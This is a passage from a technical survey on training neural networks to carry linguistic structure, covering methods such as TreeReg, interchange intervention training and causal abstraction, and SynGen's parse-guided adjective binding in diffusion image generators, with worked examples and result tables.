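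The most striking result is on inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Nandi and colleagues trained Sheared Llama, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, on a standard dataset called MultiNLI and tested it on MoNLI, which targets negation. For example, "The man does not own a mammal" implies "The man does not own a dog", but not the other way round.

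The model scored 50.3% on MoNLI before training on MultiNLI and 1.9% after it. With TreeReg added to the training, it scored 43.5%. The abstract gives the difference between the two trained models as 41.2 points, but these scores differ by 41.6. The benefit was much smaller on MED, a second adversarial test, where the model scored 45.8% with TreeReg and 43.1% without it. Both trained models did worse on both tests than the original model, so TreeReg reduced the drop in scores but did not teach the model to reason about negation.

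A score of 1.9% is far too low for guessing, but it doesn't show what the model was doing wrong. A model that ignored "not" would reverse nearly every answer, and a model that answered "contradiction" whenever it saw "not" would score just as badly, because that answer was available but never correct on MoNLI. The improvement to 43.5% is evidence about generalisation, but it doesn't show which shortcut TreeReg discouraged.

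### Reading the tree back

The scores that define the loss can also be used to recover a tree from the trained model. The procedure splits the sentence where the score is highest, then repeats this within each part. In the toy example, this gives the parser's tree. Unlike an ordinary probe, the procedure has no weights of its own to learn.

The recovered brackets had an F1 score of 95.2 when compared with automatic parses of held-out news, and 88.4 when compared with the hand-made parses of the Penn Treebank. On a collection of questions, they scored 91.6, while the Berkeley Neural Parser, a dedicated parsing program, scored 87.7. The errors are easy to inspect. For example, in "What debts did Qintex group leave?" the model grouped "group" with "leave" instead of with "Qintex".

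The trees were close to random at layer 1, improved steadily up to layer 12, and were almost random again by layer 16. Nandi and colleagues conclude that the last layers compute something non-syntactic from the syntactic representation at layer 12. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by editing the representation. One could rotate the vectors in the Qintex question until the best split moved to the right place, then check whether the model's next-word probabilities changed. If they didn't, the tree would be only a readable by-product. There is good evidence that TreeReg helps generalisation, but so far the claim about explanation is supported only by the fact that the trees are readable.

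### Rewarding and penalising syntactic attention

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), published two years before TreeReg, used an added loss to test a structure that develops by itself. In BERT, a Transformer trained to fill in hidden words, some attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relations. When the hidden word is "nests", one head may draw on the adjective "ugly" and another on the verb "builds".

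Chen and colleagues saw this pattern appear abruptly during training, at the start of a steep fall in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Scores on BLiMP jumped shortly afterwards. This order suggests that syntactic attention made the grammatical gains possible, but across training runs with different random seeds, models with more syntactic attention were not more capable.

To find out, they changed the loss:

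L = L_MLM + λ Σ γ(x, y)

Here L_MLM is the usual loss for hidden words, and the sum covers every pair of words that a dependency parse links directly. The score γ(x, y) is the largest attention weight between the two words. Suppose it is 0.6 for "ugly" and "nests" and 0.3 for "builds" and "nests". With λ = 0.001 these pairs add 0.0009 to the loss, so the model benefits from attending elsewhere. With a negative λ they lower the loss, so it benefits from attending to grammatical neighbours even more. After 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs, the results were:

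| Syntactic attention | Hidden-word loss | Language understanding (GLUE) | Grammar (BLiMP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the structure lowered the model's grammar score. A general decline in quality is unlikely to explain this, because promoting the structure produced an even worse model by the first two measures without lowering its grammar score.

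Neither observing attention nor probing could have shown whether the model relied on the pattern. Editing the finished network can also mislead, because other parts may have come to depend on a structure that is no longer needed, so removing it causes damage anyway. Chen and colleagues instead suppressed the pattern from the start of training, which left the model free to learn grammar another way, and it only partly succeeded. Its score of 0.67 was still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so syntactic attention was necessary for some grammatical knowledge but not all of it. However, the penalty blocks a direct route between related words, whatever information travels along it, so the result shows that the model needed the route but not that it used the attention weights as a parse.

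The experiment gives reason for caution in using parse-like attention to explain a model's behavior, because the model whose attention looked most like a parse performed worst of the four on the task it was trained for. Chen and colleagues suggest that syntactic attention is a simple strategy that can prevent more useful ones from developing if it takes hold too early. This would explain why briefly suppressing it helped slightly, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. The worst models were those for which the penalty ended at around 6,000 steps, while the alternative strategy was forming.

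*Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) has since adapted this method of reading syntax from attention so that it works with models like GPT-2, which have access only to the preceding words.

### Replacing the parse while the model runs

An older design allows a more direct test of whether a model uses its tree. In *Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention for Semantic Role Labeling*, Strubell, Verga and colleagues (2018) trained a model to identify who did what to whom in an event. They trained one attention head to focus on each word's parent in the dependency tree. During training, they gave the later layers the correct trees, and those layers learned to rely on them. When the model runs, a user can replace that head's attention weights with a tree from any other parser, without retraining.

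| Source of the tree | F1, news test | F1, test on other genres |
|---|---|---|
| no syntax in the model | 83.72 | 71.51 |
| the model's own parse | 83.61 | 71.91 |
| a stronger parser | 84.99 | 74.66 |

Learning to parse brought almost no benefit by itself, but substituting a better parse helped. On the development data, hand-annotated trees raised the score from 82.24 to 86.81. Only the parse changed between those two runs, so it must have caused the improvement.

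This is better evidence about what explains the model's decisions than any readable tree. A user who suspects that a wrong attachment caused a wrong role can correct the attachment and see whether the role changes. But the tree accounts for only part of the model's behaviour, since the version with no syntax did nearly as well. With stronger word vectors as input, the stronger parser's advantage on the news test shrank from 1.38 points to 0.35.

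In *Tree-Planted Transformers*, Yoshida, Someya and Oseki (2024) adapted supervised attention to language models that generate text. Such a model can't attend to the next word's parent if the parent comes later in the sentence, so they gave one attention head a target based on distance in the tree. When the model predicts a word, the target weight for each earlier word is proportional to e^(−d), where d is the number of links in the tree between that word and the predicted one.

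In a dependency tree of "The author next to the senators is good" with "is" as the root, "author" is one link from "is" and "senators" is four. The target attention is about 52% on "author" and less than 3% on "senators", the right preference for choosing "is" over "are". The tree is available only during training, so the model has to learn to anticipate where the next word will attach.

SyntaxGym scores rose from 71.7 to 77.1, while perplexity barely changed. Randomly generated distances gave a score of 69.0, so the gain again came from real syntax. Supervising one of the model's 144 attention heads worked better than supervising several, and a very high weight on the tree loss undid much of the gain. TreeReg also worked best when applied to a small share of its layer. Models seem to benefit from some syntactic structure as long as most of their capacity is free for other things. Yoshida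 and colleagues measured only grammar and perplexity, so their results are only about generalisation.

### When the model has to find its own trees

Unlike all these methods, the Tree Transformer, an architecture from 2019, does not need parsed sentences. At each layer it estimates the probability that each pair of neighbouring words belongs to the same constituent. It then multiplies the attention between any two words by the product of the probabilities for the neighbouring pairs from one word to the other. The probabilities can only grow from one layer to the next, so small groups merge into larger ones.

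Ginn (2024), in *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency*, trained a BERT-sized version on 51 million tokens and looked at the trees it had learned. The neighbour probabilities were close to 50% at the first layer, 75% at the second and 87.5% at the third. Those are the values the formula gives when the model has no preference about where to split. Small deviations still made some trees more common than others:

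- In sentences such as "the dogs run", it joined "the" to the noun first in 93% of cases, as most linguists would.
- When there was an adjective, it joined the determiner to the adjective before the noun in 82% of cases. Most theories would group the adjective with the noun.
- It kept a relative clause together as one constituent in only 5% of cases.

Ginn suspects that the model only learned to merge the first two words of a sentence, which would explain the first two results.

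The trees helped little. Ginn trained models to detect subject-verb agreement errors, then tested them on sentences where matching the verb to the nearest noun gives the wrong answer. The pretrained Tree Transformer had an F1 score of 66.7, compared with 65.5 for pretrained BERT and 67.4 for a BERT with no pretraining. On sentences with many nested clauses, the pretrained Tree Transformer scored 57.4 and pretrained BERT 54.6, but Ginn notes that imposing any structure, even a random one, can produce gains of that size.

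The Tree Transformer fails on both counts, and the failure is especially informative about explanation, because the trees constrain the model's attention, and so are part of how it works, but carry little information a person could use. The result doesn't count against TreeReg or tree-planting, because those methods supply the parses. The model was also small by current standards and was tested on one rule of English. Ginn's proposed reasons do fit the other findings, though, since the Tree Transformer imposes a single tree on all attention heads at every layer, while the more successful methods constrain a few heads at one layer.

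### Larger models

If syntax training mainly makes up for a shortage of data, its benefits should shrink as models train on more text. TreeReg's results suggest that they do. When Nandi and colleagues continued training Sheared Llama on news, TreeReg added only 1.6 points on SyntaxGym and 1.2 on BLiMP. They left larger-scale training to future work.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, went further with a different method, in models of up to a billion parameters trained on about 100 billion tokens of text. They wrote the parse into the text itself, as in "(S Cats (VP chase mice VP) S)", and trained the model to predict the brackets along with the words. The brackets more than double the length of the text, which gives the model more steps of computation per word. To allow for this, they trained other models on text with meaningless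 pause tokens between the words. The results at a billion parameters were:

| Training text | BLiMP | SyntaxGym | Average of 11 other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| words only | 79.65 | 88.01 | 53.20 |
| brackets | 81.79 | 89.95 | 53.56 |
| brackets, with closing ones doubled | 80.98 | 89.00 | 55.88 |
| two pauses after each word | 80.36 | 86.59 | 55.80 |

The brackets still gave an advantage in grammar. On the other tasks, which test common sense, science and general knowledge, the best bracketed model tied with the model with pauses, so extra computation could explain its lead over the plain-text model.

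The grammatical advantage was also smaller here, where brackets raised BLiMP scores by about 2 points, compared with 10 in models of 100 million parameters. Those smaller models had learned from a much smaller collection of BBC news, so the comparison can't separate the effect of model size from that of more varied text. The remaining advantage probably comes from syntax. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025) found that brackets that always branch left, or always branch right, gave significantly worse SyntaxGym scores than real parses.

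In these tests, an outside parser supplied the brackets in the text, so they don't reveal how the model itself analysed the sentence. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may use each closing bracket to sum up the phrase before it, and note that testing this would require intervening on its internal representations or attention.

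## Training a network to carry out a stated causal model

A penalty like TreeReg's can make a model's vectors match a parse without making its answers depend on those vectors. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trains for that dependence directly. In its method, interchange intervention training, the researcher writes a small program that solves the task in named steps and assigns each step to a place in the network. During training, the researcher copies the network's state at one of these places from a run on one input into a run on another, and makes the matching swap in the program. The loss penalizes the network when its answer differs from the program's.

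### Swapping one step of a calculation

Geiger and colleagues call the program a *causal model*, because it states which quantities determine which others. Their smallest example computes "and". It stores its first input as V₁ and its second as V₂, and outputs true if both are true. They compare it with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂ (1 for true, 0 for false), and two internal units:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

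h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

The network outputs true when h₁ + h₂ − 1 is above zero. This value is 0.05 for the input (1, 1) and negative for the other three inputs, so the network is right on all four.

We assign V₁ to h₁ and V₂ to h₂. We then run the network on (1, 1), the *base* input, but replace the value of h₁ with its value from a run on (1, 0), the *source* input. The first input is true in both, so the causal model still outputs true. In the network, however, h₁ drops from 0.5 to 0.45 because it also depends slightly on the second input. The total becomes exactly 0, and the output is false.

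With 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two places to swap, there are 32 possible swaps, and the network's output differs from the causal model's on six of them. Its *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps on which the two outputs match, is therefore 81.25%. One training step raised the weight of 0.45 to 0.5012 and the weight of 0.5 to 0.5512, and slightly changed the output weights. This raised the accuracy to 100% without changing the network's answers to ordinary inputs.

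A causal model C is a *causal abstraction* of a network N if the two agree on every such swap. For every base input b and source input s,

C(b, with V from s) = N(b, with Π(V) from s),

where Π(V) is the place in the network assigned to the variable V, and the network's answer is its most probable output. The training loss adds a term for the swaps to the usual one:

L = L_task(b) + λ × L_swap(b, s)

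L_swap is the negative log probability that the network, after the swap, assigns to the causal model's answer. The causal model supplies the answers, so nobody has to label the swaps by hand. Because the copied values came from the source run, training adjusts the earlier layers for their part in both runs.

### A worked example with two pairs of sentences

The method's main test on language was MQNLI, an artificial dataset for the same inference task as MultiNLI, with the answers "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral". The base below is an example from Geiger and colleagues. Suppose the source is the pair in the second row:

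| Input | First sentence | Second sentence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Every baker happily eats some stale bread | Some angry baker does not eat some bread | contradiction |
| Source | No chef drops every plate | No chef angrily drops every plate | entailment |

The causal model has one intermediate variable, the relation between the two verb phrases (adverb, verb and object). In the base, "happily eats some stale bread" implies "eats some bread", so the first phrase is narrower. If every baker does the narrower thing, every angry baker must also do the broader one, so the sentences contradict each other. In the source, "angrily drops every plate" implies "drops every plate", so the second phrase is narrower.

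After the swap, the causal model keeps the base's bakers and its "not" but uses the source's relation. The first statement is now that every baker does something, and the second is that some angry baker does not do a narrower version of it. For example, the two could be "every baker eats bread" and "some angry baker does not eat bread happily". Both can be true and neither follows from the other, so the predicted answer is "neutral". This differs from the answers to both the base and the source, so the network can't get it right by repeating either answer.

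The network is BERT, and the variable is assigned to the vector for the first sentence's verb at one chosen layer. The researcher runs BERT on the source, replaces the vector for "eats" in the base run with the vector for "drops", and then runs the remaining layers. Suppose the result is 70% contradiction, 20% neutral and 10% entailment. The error is the negative log of the probability of "neutral", −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If training raises that probability to 90%, the error falls to about 0.11. For that to happen, the verb's vector has to carry the relation between the phrases, and the later layers have to use that relation instead of what they could work out from "happily" and "stale", whose vectors still come from the base run.

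### Results on the inference task

Geiger and colleagues trained BERT on 500,000 sentence pairs, splitting the data to make the test combinations as hard as was fair. Each pass used 50,000 bases with 20 sources each, and they tried to make half of the swaps change the correct answer. They weighted the two loss terms equally. In earlier work, BERT had reached about 90% on this dataset, and swaps had shown that it only partly represented the phrase relation. With the new training, it scored close to 100% on both ordinary questions and swaps when the chosen layer was the sixth or later. Earlier layers worked less well, presumably because the verb's vector did not yet contain enough information from the other words.

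The most informative comparison is with data augmentation, in which the researchers moved verb phrases between examples as text and used the causal model to label the new sentences. BERT then answered ordinary questions perfectly, but its accuracy on swaps was very low. Both kinds of training used the same causal model, but only data augmentation failed to put the relation where the researchers wanted it.

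Geiger and colleagues conclude that an interpretable solution needs training on swaps. Their result supports a narrower claim, because they tested every network at the location that swap training had targeted. A network trained on augmented text might compute the same relation at a different word or across several words.

### Digits and commands

In a second experiment, each input was a square of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. Some digits never appeared in certain positions during training. For example, the top-right digit was never 1, 2 or 3. The causal model had one variable for each digit, and the researchers assigned each variable to the quarter of an early layer that lay above its image. Accuracy on the combinations left out of training was:

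| Training | Ordinary questions | Swaps |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.00 | 20.60 |
| joint training with a probe | 0.00 | 20.50 |
| augmented images | 90.90 | 92.00 |
| swaps within one position only | 0.09 | 16.88 |
| swaps within and between positions | 93.93 | 94.85 |
| the same, with a probe | 96.01 | 96.64 |

In joint training, a probe learns to read each variable of the causal model from its assigned place in the network, and the probe's errors are used to update both the probe and the network. Joint training alone did not improve generalisation.

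The gain depended entirely on swaps between positions. These swaps can put the code for a top-left 1 into the top-right slot, a combination missing from the training images. So the network did practice on the missing cases, but as internal states rather than images. Augmented images gave it similar practice, so the fair measure of the swaps' benefit is the three-point gain over augmentation, from 90.90 to 93.93.

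The third experiment comes closer to the binding of adjectives and nouns. A network read commands such as "walk to the yellow square" and produced a route through a grid. The researchers divided the noun's vector of 75 numbers into three blocks of 25, for size, colour and shape. Copying the colour block from "yellow circle" into a run on "red square" should then send the agent to a yellow square. They did the same with the horizontal and vertical distances to the target. The table gives the percentage of routes that were exactly right:

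| Training | Unseen colour and shape | Unseen size and shape | Unseen direction | Longer routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 55.98 | 41.67 | 0.00 | 5.72 |
| with a probe | 76.91 | 39.46 | 0.00 | 9.05 |
| with swaps | 74.12 | 65.65 | 0.26 | 10.20 |
| with both | 80.37 | 74.84 | 14.72 | 25.82 |

Swaps did much better than a probe for sizes, but no better for colours. Only the combination of the two made progress on new directions and longer routes, and it still got most routes wrong.

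In both experiments, the results depended on where in the network each step of the causal model was assigned. In the digit network, the method did not work at layers nearer the output. In the command network, Geiger and colleagues found that a different assignment could change the results substantially.

### Giving word pieces their letters

Most language models have no direct access to spelling, because their tokens don't mark individual letters. The word "stressed", for example, is a single token. In *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used swaps to encode letters in the token vectors of T5-small, a Transformer with 60 million parameters that turns one text into another. Of the 512 numbers in each vector, they set aside 16 for each of up to 16 characters and left the other 256 free.

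In a string-reversal task, "abc" should give "cba". The causal model stores the three letters and prints them backwards. If the third letter of "abc" takes the value of the first letter of "def", the causal model outputs "dba". In the network, the researchers copy the 16 numbers for "d" into the slot for "c" and train the network to output "dba" too. Because the numbers are copied from the first slot to the third, the network has to use the same code for "d" in every position. The method is *type-level* because any character variable can take its value from any other. In Smolensky's terms, the slots are roles and the letter codes are fillers.

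| Task (percentage correct) | T5 | T5 with swaps | ByT5, a character-level model |
|---|---|---|---|
| reversing, familiar tokens | 49.29 | 59.72 | 99.22 |
| reversing, unfamiliar tokens | 0.25 | 28.01 | 99.09 |
| unscrambling words, unfamiliar tokens | 2.91 | 72.63 | 74.71 |
| correcting typos that depend on context | 36.59 | 46.55 | 33.66 |
| finding a hidden word from a reworded definition | 64.13 | 64.82 | 57.52 |

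A model that reads single characters is still far better at plain reversal. The swaps helped most on tasks that required both spelling and meaning, such as correcting "actuall" to "actual" in "the actuall name" but to "actually" in "was actuall happy". In the hidden-word task, the gain of 0.69 points is too small to mean much. GPT-3, a far larger model, corrected 78.4% of the context-dependent typos without this training.

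The gains on unfamiliar tokens came from an extra step. Huang and colleagues averaged the code for each letter over 2,000 training examples. When a new token arrived, they replaced it with familiar tokens and wrote the codes for the new token's letters into the familiar tokens' slots. Ordinary T5 has no such slots, so the comparison is partly between a model with this step and one without it. The step is also good evidence that the network's later layers take their information about letters from the slots, because otherwise writing letters there would not have raised accuracy on unscrambling from 3% to 73%.

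Training took 2.5 times as long with this method, but running the model on ordinary inputs required no extra computation. Plots of the slots showed a separate cluster for each letter, with vowels mostly apart from consonants. The same positions in ordinary T5 showed no such pattern.

### What a loss of zero guarantees

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the swap loss is zero, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. They reason that no term in the loss can be negative, so a total of zero means every term is zero, and a term is zero only if the network's answer matches the causal model's.

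The guarantee covers only what the loss adds up:

- It holds for the inputs in the sum. If these are a sample of sentences, the network may depart from the causal model on any other sentence.
- It holds at the assigned place, for values that the network itself computes on one of those inputs. Other values could have any effect.
- It treats one variable at a time. Replacing two variables at once, from two different sources, is a separate test.

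In practice the loss doesn't reach zero, since that would require a probability of exactly 1 for every correct answer. It doesn't need to, because the "and" network matched its causal model on all 32 swaps while its loss was still positive. Researchers therefore report accuracy on a sample of swaps, which estimates how closely the causal model describes the network. Many swaps create combinations of values that no real input produces, such as h₁ = 0.45 together with h₂ = 0.55 in the "and" network. Some of the training therefore shapes how the network behaves in states it would never otherwise enter.

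A perfect score also does not show that the causal model is the right account of the language, because the researcher chose the model and training made the network conform to it. A different program for the baker sentences could first relate "every baker eats" to "some angry baker does not eat" and bring in the objects afterwards. If it gave the same answers, training might install it just as well, and each causal model would then accurately describe the network trained to carry it out. Researchers would need evidence from English to decide which model is the better account of the language.

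*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes training in which the researcher supplies no causal model. The learner has to infer regularities from each intervention and what followed it, without being told which parts of the network are critical or redundant.

### When the map can be anything

Researchers also apply causal abstraction to networks trained without swaps. They then have to find where the network represents each variable, which may not be in a distinct block of numbers. So they usually transform the network's vectors with an *alignment map*, make the swap, and transform the result back. A more flexible map can do more of the computation by itself.

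Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give a simple case in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Given two pairs of shapes, a circuit must answer yes if both pairs match or both differ, and no otherwise. One circuit stores whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Another stores the final answer and whether the first pair matches. The second circuit doesn't store whether the second pair matches, but a map can reconstruct this from the first pair's result and the final answer, which together determine it. With that map, the second circuit counts as carrying out the first circuit's algorithm.

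Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a general version in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the map is unrestricted, then under fairly mild conditions any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are, and the network must be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order. At every layer, different inputs must give different vectors, and every output must be reachable from some vector. Roughly speaking, the distinct vectors let the map identify the input, and the reachable outputs let it select a vector that produces whatever answer the algorithm requires. The map then works like a lookup table, so the match doesn't show how the network reaches its answers.

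Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. They used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm's one variable recorded the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm's accuracy on swaps was 100% even for untrained models with random weights. With linear maps, accuracy became nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

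However, the flexible maps' accuracy fell to a low level when the test sentences used names that were not in the maps' training data. Sutter and colleagues take this as a sign that generalisation should be crucial to such analyses. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that even a contrived map shows that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, but they similarly hold that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs.

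Interchange intervention training avoids much of the problem because the researcher fixes the place before training. Copying the verb's vector, or 16 numbers for a letter, involves no map that could learn the task. The network itself has to change, and the low scores of networks trained in other ways show that a match doesn't arise automatically. The researcher can still try several places and report the best, but choosing among six layers of BERT gives far less freedom than fitting a non-linear map with thousands of weights. Fixing the place in advance doesn't help with a network that someone else has already trained, because there the researcher is trying to find the place. A later section covers causal proxy models, which use swap training to explain another model.

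*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses the method to build a causal structure into networks that predict glucose for people with type 1 diabetes. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) uses swaps to train a non-linear map. Each training pair has one prompt with a certain feature and one without it, and the map learns to isolate the feature in a few coordinates that can be transferred from one prompt to the other. The result of Sutter and colleagues directly concerns maps of this kind, so the evidence to look for is success on prompts unlike the training pairs.

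The linguists Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, defend the study of grammar inside language models but warn that an overly expressive method can find structure that isn't there. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a position paper, proposes that linguistic theory should limit which maps between a causal model and a network count as valid. Its templates include sound rules, word formation and syntactic dependencies. One example is vowel harmony, in which the vowels of a word have to match.

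Turkish shows how such a limit could work. The plural ending is "-ler" after a front vowel, as in "evler" (houses), and "-lar" after a back vowel, as in "atlar" (horses), and the same rule governs many other endings. If a researcher claims to have found where a model stores the front or back quality of a stem's vowel, swapping that state between the two nouns should change the plural and the other endings together. If only the plural changed, the claim would be wrong, even if accuracy on plurals were high. This test makes it harder to present a contrived map as a discovery, though it relies on the linguistic theory being right about which endings belong together.

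## Making image generators attach adjectives to the right nouns

Most of the methods so far act on a network during training. *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models* (Rassin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) introduced SynGen, which intervenes while a model generates an image and doesn't change the model's weights. SynGen parses the prompt, measures whether each adjective influences the same part of the image as its noun, and adjusts the unfinished image if it doesn't.

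### How a prompt becomes an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of, say, 50 steps. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the generator used with SynGen, does this to a *latent*, a compressed version of the image, then converts the result to pixels.

A separate network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into one vector per token. At each step, every small region of the image uses these vectors through *cross-attention*, with queries from the image and keys from the prompt. A token's attention weights across the image form its cross-attention map. The map for "flamingo" should be strongest where the flamingo will appear.

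Given "a pink sunflower and a yellow flamingo", generators of this kind often produced a yellow sunflower and a pink flamingo. Rassin and colleagues describe related errors. For "a pink clock and a brown chair", pink also appeared on the chair. For "a spiky bowl and a green cat", the spikes appeared on a plant that the prompt didn't mention. For "a furry baby rabbit", the generators drew human infants, presumably because they treated "baby" as a separate object.

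Rassin and colleagues suspected that the text encoder was causing adjectives to attach to the wrong nouns. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP, which learned by matching whole captions to images, and earlier work had found that CLIP represents sentence structure poorly. If the encoder passes on "pink", "sunflower", "yellow" and "flamingo" without indicating which color belongs to which object, the image generator still has to solve the binding problem.

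### From a parse to a loss

SynGen first parses the prompt with spaCy, an ordinary dependency parser. It then finds every noun that doesn't modify another noun and collects that noun's modifiers. For "a black striped dog", it pairs "black" with "dog" and "striped" with "dog". In "baby rabbit", the parser marks "baby" as a modifier, so SynGen pairs it with "rabbit".

The next step is to compare cross-attention maps. SynGen divides each token's weights by their sum, so that every map adds up to 1, and measures the distance between two maps A and B as

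dist(A, B) = ½ Σ A ln(A/B) + ½ Σ B ln(B/A),

where the sums cover all the regions. This is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero for identical maps and has no upper limit. Take an image of three pixels with the sunflower on the left and the flamingo on the right:

| Word | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| pink | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| sunflower | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| flamingo | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

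The two halves of the formula combine into ½ Σ (A − B) ln(A/B). For "pink" and "sunflower", the left pixel contributes 0.1 × ln(0.8/0.7) = 0.013, the middle pixel contributes −0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.069, and the right pixel contributes nothing. Half the total is about 0.04. For "pink" and "flamingo", the left and right pixels each contribute 0.7 × ln 8 = 1.46, and half the total is 1.46.

The loss has an attracting part and a repelling part:

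L = Σ dist(m, n) − Σ average over u of ½ [dist(m, u) + dist(u, n)]

Both sums cover every pair of a modifier m and its noun n. The attracting part is small when the maps of m and n overlap. In the repelling part, u ranges over the words outside the noun's group, and the minus sign makes the loss fall as those words' maps move away from the pair's maps.

To keep the example short, suppose "flamingo" is the only such word. The distance between "sunflower" and "flamingo" is 1.35, so the loss for "pink sunflower" is 0.04 − ½ (1.46 + 1.35) = −1.36. If the map for "pink" exactly matched the map for "flamingo", the loss would be 1.35 − ½ (0 + 1.35) = 0.67. Lowering the loss therefore moves the pink from the flamingo to the sunflower.

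SynGen does this by changing the latent z. It calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each number of z, then takes a step downhill:

z′ = z − α ∇L

The step size α is 20, and the generator continues removing noise from z′. TreeReg and tree-planting also use a parse to define a loss, but they use that loss to update the model's weights during training. SynGen applies its loss separately to each image and doesn't carry the changes over to the next one.

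The adjustment takes place in the first 25 of the 50 steps. When it was applied in fewer steps, attributes still leaked onto the wrong objects, and when it was applied in all 50, more of the images came out blurred. Generating an image took 9.8 seconds on average, compared with 4 seconds for Stable Diffusion alone.

### What human raters found

Rassin and colleagues used three sets of prompts. The first comes from earlier work on a method called Attend-and-Excite and has 177 simple prompts, such as "a frog and a brown apple". The second has 600 natural sentences from a larger collection called ABC-6K, each with at least two colours, such as "a white bench in front of a green bush". They wrote the third themselves, a challenge set of 600 prompts with up to three modifiers per noun, such as "a blue furry spotted bird".

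They compared SynGen with Stable Diffusion and two methods built on it. Attend-and-Excite strengthens the attention to whichever noun the image is neglecting most. Structured Diffusion encodes each noun phrase separately. Three raters saw all four images for each prompt and picked the one that best matched it, or judged them equally good or equally bad. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a majority picked each method:

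| Prompts | SynGen | Attend-and-Excite | Structured Diffusion | Stable Diffusion | No winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple | 38.4 | 18.1 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 37.3 |
| natural | 28.0 | 11.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 50.2 |
| challenge | 24.8 | 13.3 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 53.7 |

SynGen won most often on every set, but about half of the natural and challenge prompts had no winner. Rassin and colleagues attribute this to prompts on which every method failed. That can't be the whole reason, because the no-winner count also includes prompts where the raters disagreed or found all four images equally good. In their conclusion, they claim an improvement of over 100% across the three sets, but SynGen's lead over Attend-and-Excite on the challenge set was 86%.

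A finer evaluation says more about binding itself. Raters went through all the simple prompts and 200 from each of the other sets. They counted how many attributes appeared on the right object (proper binding), how many appeared on a wrong one (improper binding) and how many objects were missing. An attribute that covered its own object and spilled onto another counted as both proper and improper. All figures are percentages:

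| Prompts | Measure | SynGen | Attend-and-Excite | Structured Diffusion | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple | proper binding | 94.8 | 81.9 | 55.7 | 59.1 |
| simple | improper binding | 23.8 | 63.8 | 67.6 | 68.6 |
| simple | missing objects | 2.8 | 1.4 | 21.1 | 20.6 |
| natural | proper binding | 63.7 | 56.3 | 51.5 | 52.7 |
| natural | improper binding | 14.4 | 26.4 | 29.5 | 27.2 |
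| natural | missing objects | 34.4 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.6 |
| challenge | proper binding | 74.9 | 52.5 | 48.7 | 47.8 |
| challenge | improper binding | 19.5 | 31.6 | 30.6 | 30.4 |
| challenge | missing objects | 16.3 | 10.8 | 28.5 | 26.2 |

On the challenge set, SynGen raised proper binding from 47.8% to 74.9% and cut improper binding from 30.4% to 19.5%. The gain in proper binding was smaller on natural sentences, where every method left out about a third of the objects. Better attention maps could help only with the objects that appeared in the image. SynGen also left out more objects than Attend-and-Excite on the challenge set. All the methods did worse as prompts gained more modifiers, but SynGen's lead grew.

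Both parts of the loss were necessary. On 100 challenge prompts, raters thought the full loss gave the best match in 27% of cases, the repelling part alone in 3% and the attracting part alone in none, with no winner for 66%. Asked which image looked best, they chose the repelling part alone for 35%, plain Stable Diffusion for 28% and the full loss for 22%. This suggests that binding adjectives accurately can make images look somewhat worse, although raters preferred the look of SynGen's images in the main comparison.

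### Better text encoders and newer methods

If a weak text encoder causes the errors, a better one should leave less for SynGen to correct. Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues (2026), in *CCG Diffusion*, ran SynGen and a method of their own on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on Sana, a newer generator that uses the language model Gemma 2 as its text encoder. They generated ten images for each of 300 prompts per category and scored them automatically on a scale from 0 to 1:

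| Generator | Method | Colour | Shape | Texture | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | none | 0.379 | 0.360 | 0.417 | 0.115 |
| Stable Diffusion | SynGen | 0.715 | 0.489 | 0.680 | 0.120 |
| Stable Diffusion | CCG Diffusion | 0.742 | 0.558 | 0.704 | 0.305 |
| Sana | none | 0.680 | 0.525 | 0.641 | 0.314 |
| Sana | SynGen | 0.802 | 0.569 | 0.709 | 0.312 |
| Sana | CCG Diffusion | 0.807 | 0.620 | 0.722 | 0.453 |

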